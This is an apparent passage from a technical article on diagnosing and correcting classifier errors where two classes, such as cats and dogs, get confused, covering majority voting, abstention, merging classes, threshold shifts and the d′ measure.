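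Voting can make a systematic error worse. Suppose three networks that sort images into cats and dogs each label a hard cat correctly with a probability of 30% and a hard dog correctly with a probability of 86%. Even if their errors are independent, a majority vote recognises only 22% of the hard cats and 95% of the hard dogs. Average recall stays at 58%, but the gap between the classes grows from 56 to 73 percentage points.

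Abstention means the classifier gives no answer when its confidence is low, which reduces errors near a well-placed boundary. In the muzzle-length example, withholding every label with a probability below 73% leaves 24% of the animals unlabeled and lowers the error rate from 15.9% for all animals to 8.8% for those still labeled.

Abstention does little to prevent confident errors. For example, the classifier trained without the dogs below 0 and the cats above 0 would not abstain on the animals near the boundary that it confidently mislabels. Abstentions can also fall mostly on one class. If the cut-off that Bou Dagher and colleagues used on photographs of the sky had been an abstention rule, the classifier would have labelled most of the clear skies but hardly any of the mixed clouds.

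Merging two classes, so that the program outputs "cat or dog", is less drastic than having it refuse to answer. This suits class-pair collapse because the classifier still separates the pair from the other classes. In the matrix for hard photographs, merging cats and dogs raised accuracy from 69% to 87%.

That gain comes from rescoring existing predictions, so it matters only if the broader answer is useful. "Cat or dog" may be enough for a wildlife camera used to find foxes, but not for a vet's records. The developer also needs a rule for when to use the broader label, based on a measure of difficulty that works without the true label, such as the amount of blur.

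Merging stops helping once the classifier can no longer recognise the pair, as happened to Miller and Nicely's listeners with m and n at −18 dB.

### A practical order

The first step is to label a small sample of hard examples. The developer should pick them with a measure of difficulty that doesn't use the classifier's answers, and label until each class has about 100. If there are four cats for every dog, this takes around 500 photographs. Labelling a random sample also shows the class shares in the hard subset, so the developer should count each class before discarding any surplus cats.

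The next step is to build the confusion matrix and check whether any pair of classes has collapsed. For each pair that appears to have collapsed, d′ helps distinguish a misplaced threshold from lost discrimination. A second labelled sample can confirm that the result was not due to chance.

If the classifier still separates the two classes well, changing the threshold is the easiest correction. The developer can choose the new threshold based on the class shares in the hard subset and how harmful each kind of error is, then apply it only to inputs that the difficulty measure ranks as hard. This correction seemed suitable for the early endosomes in the microscopy dataset.

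If separation is poor, the developer should check whether people given the same inputs can tell the hard examples apart. If they can, the inputs contain enough information, and the classifier needs more hard examples of both classes. The most useful are those in which the usual cue points to the wrong class, such as cats on grass. They have to be new photographs, because Pukowski and Osmani found that copies of old ones did not help.

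If people can't tell two classes apart either, more examples of the same kind are unlikely to help, but a better camera or a second photograph might. Otherwise, the classifier should output the merged class, or no answer if even that is unreliable.

The hard examples of A and B show why this order matters. The classifier gets 50% of them right, and under the bell-curve assumption the best threshold would raise this to about 82%. But always answering "B" would get 80% right, and the new threshold would find only 20% of the As. With a d′ of about 1, this pair needs more data or a coarser label.
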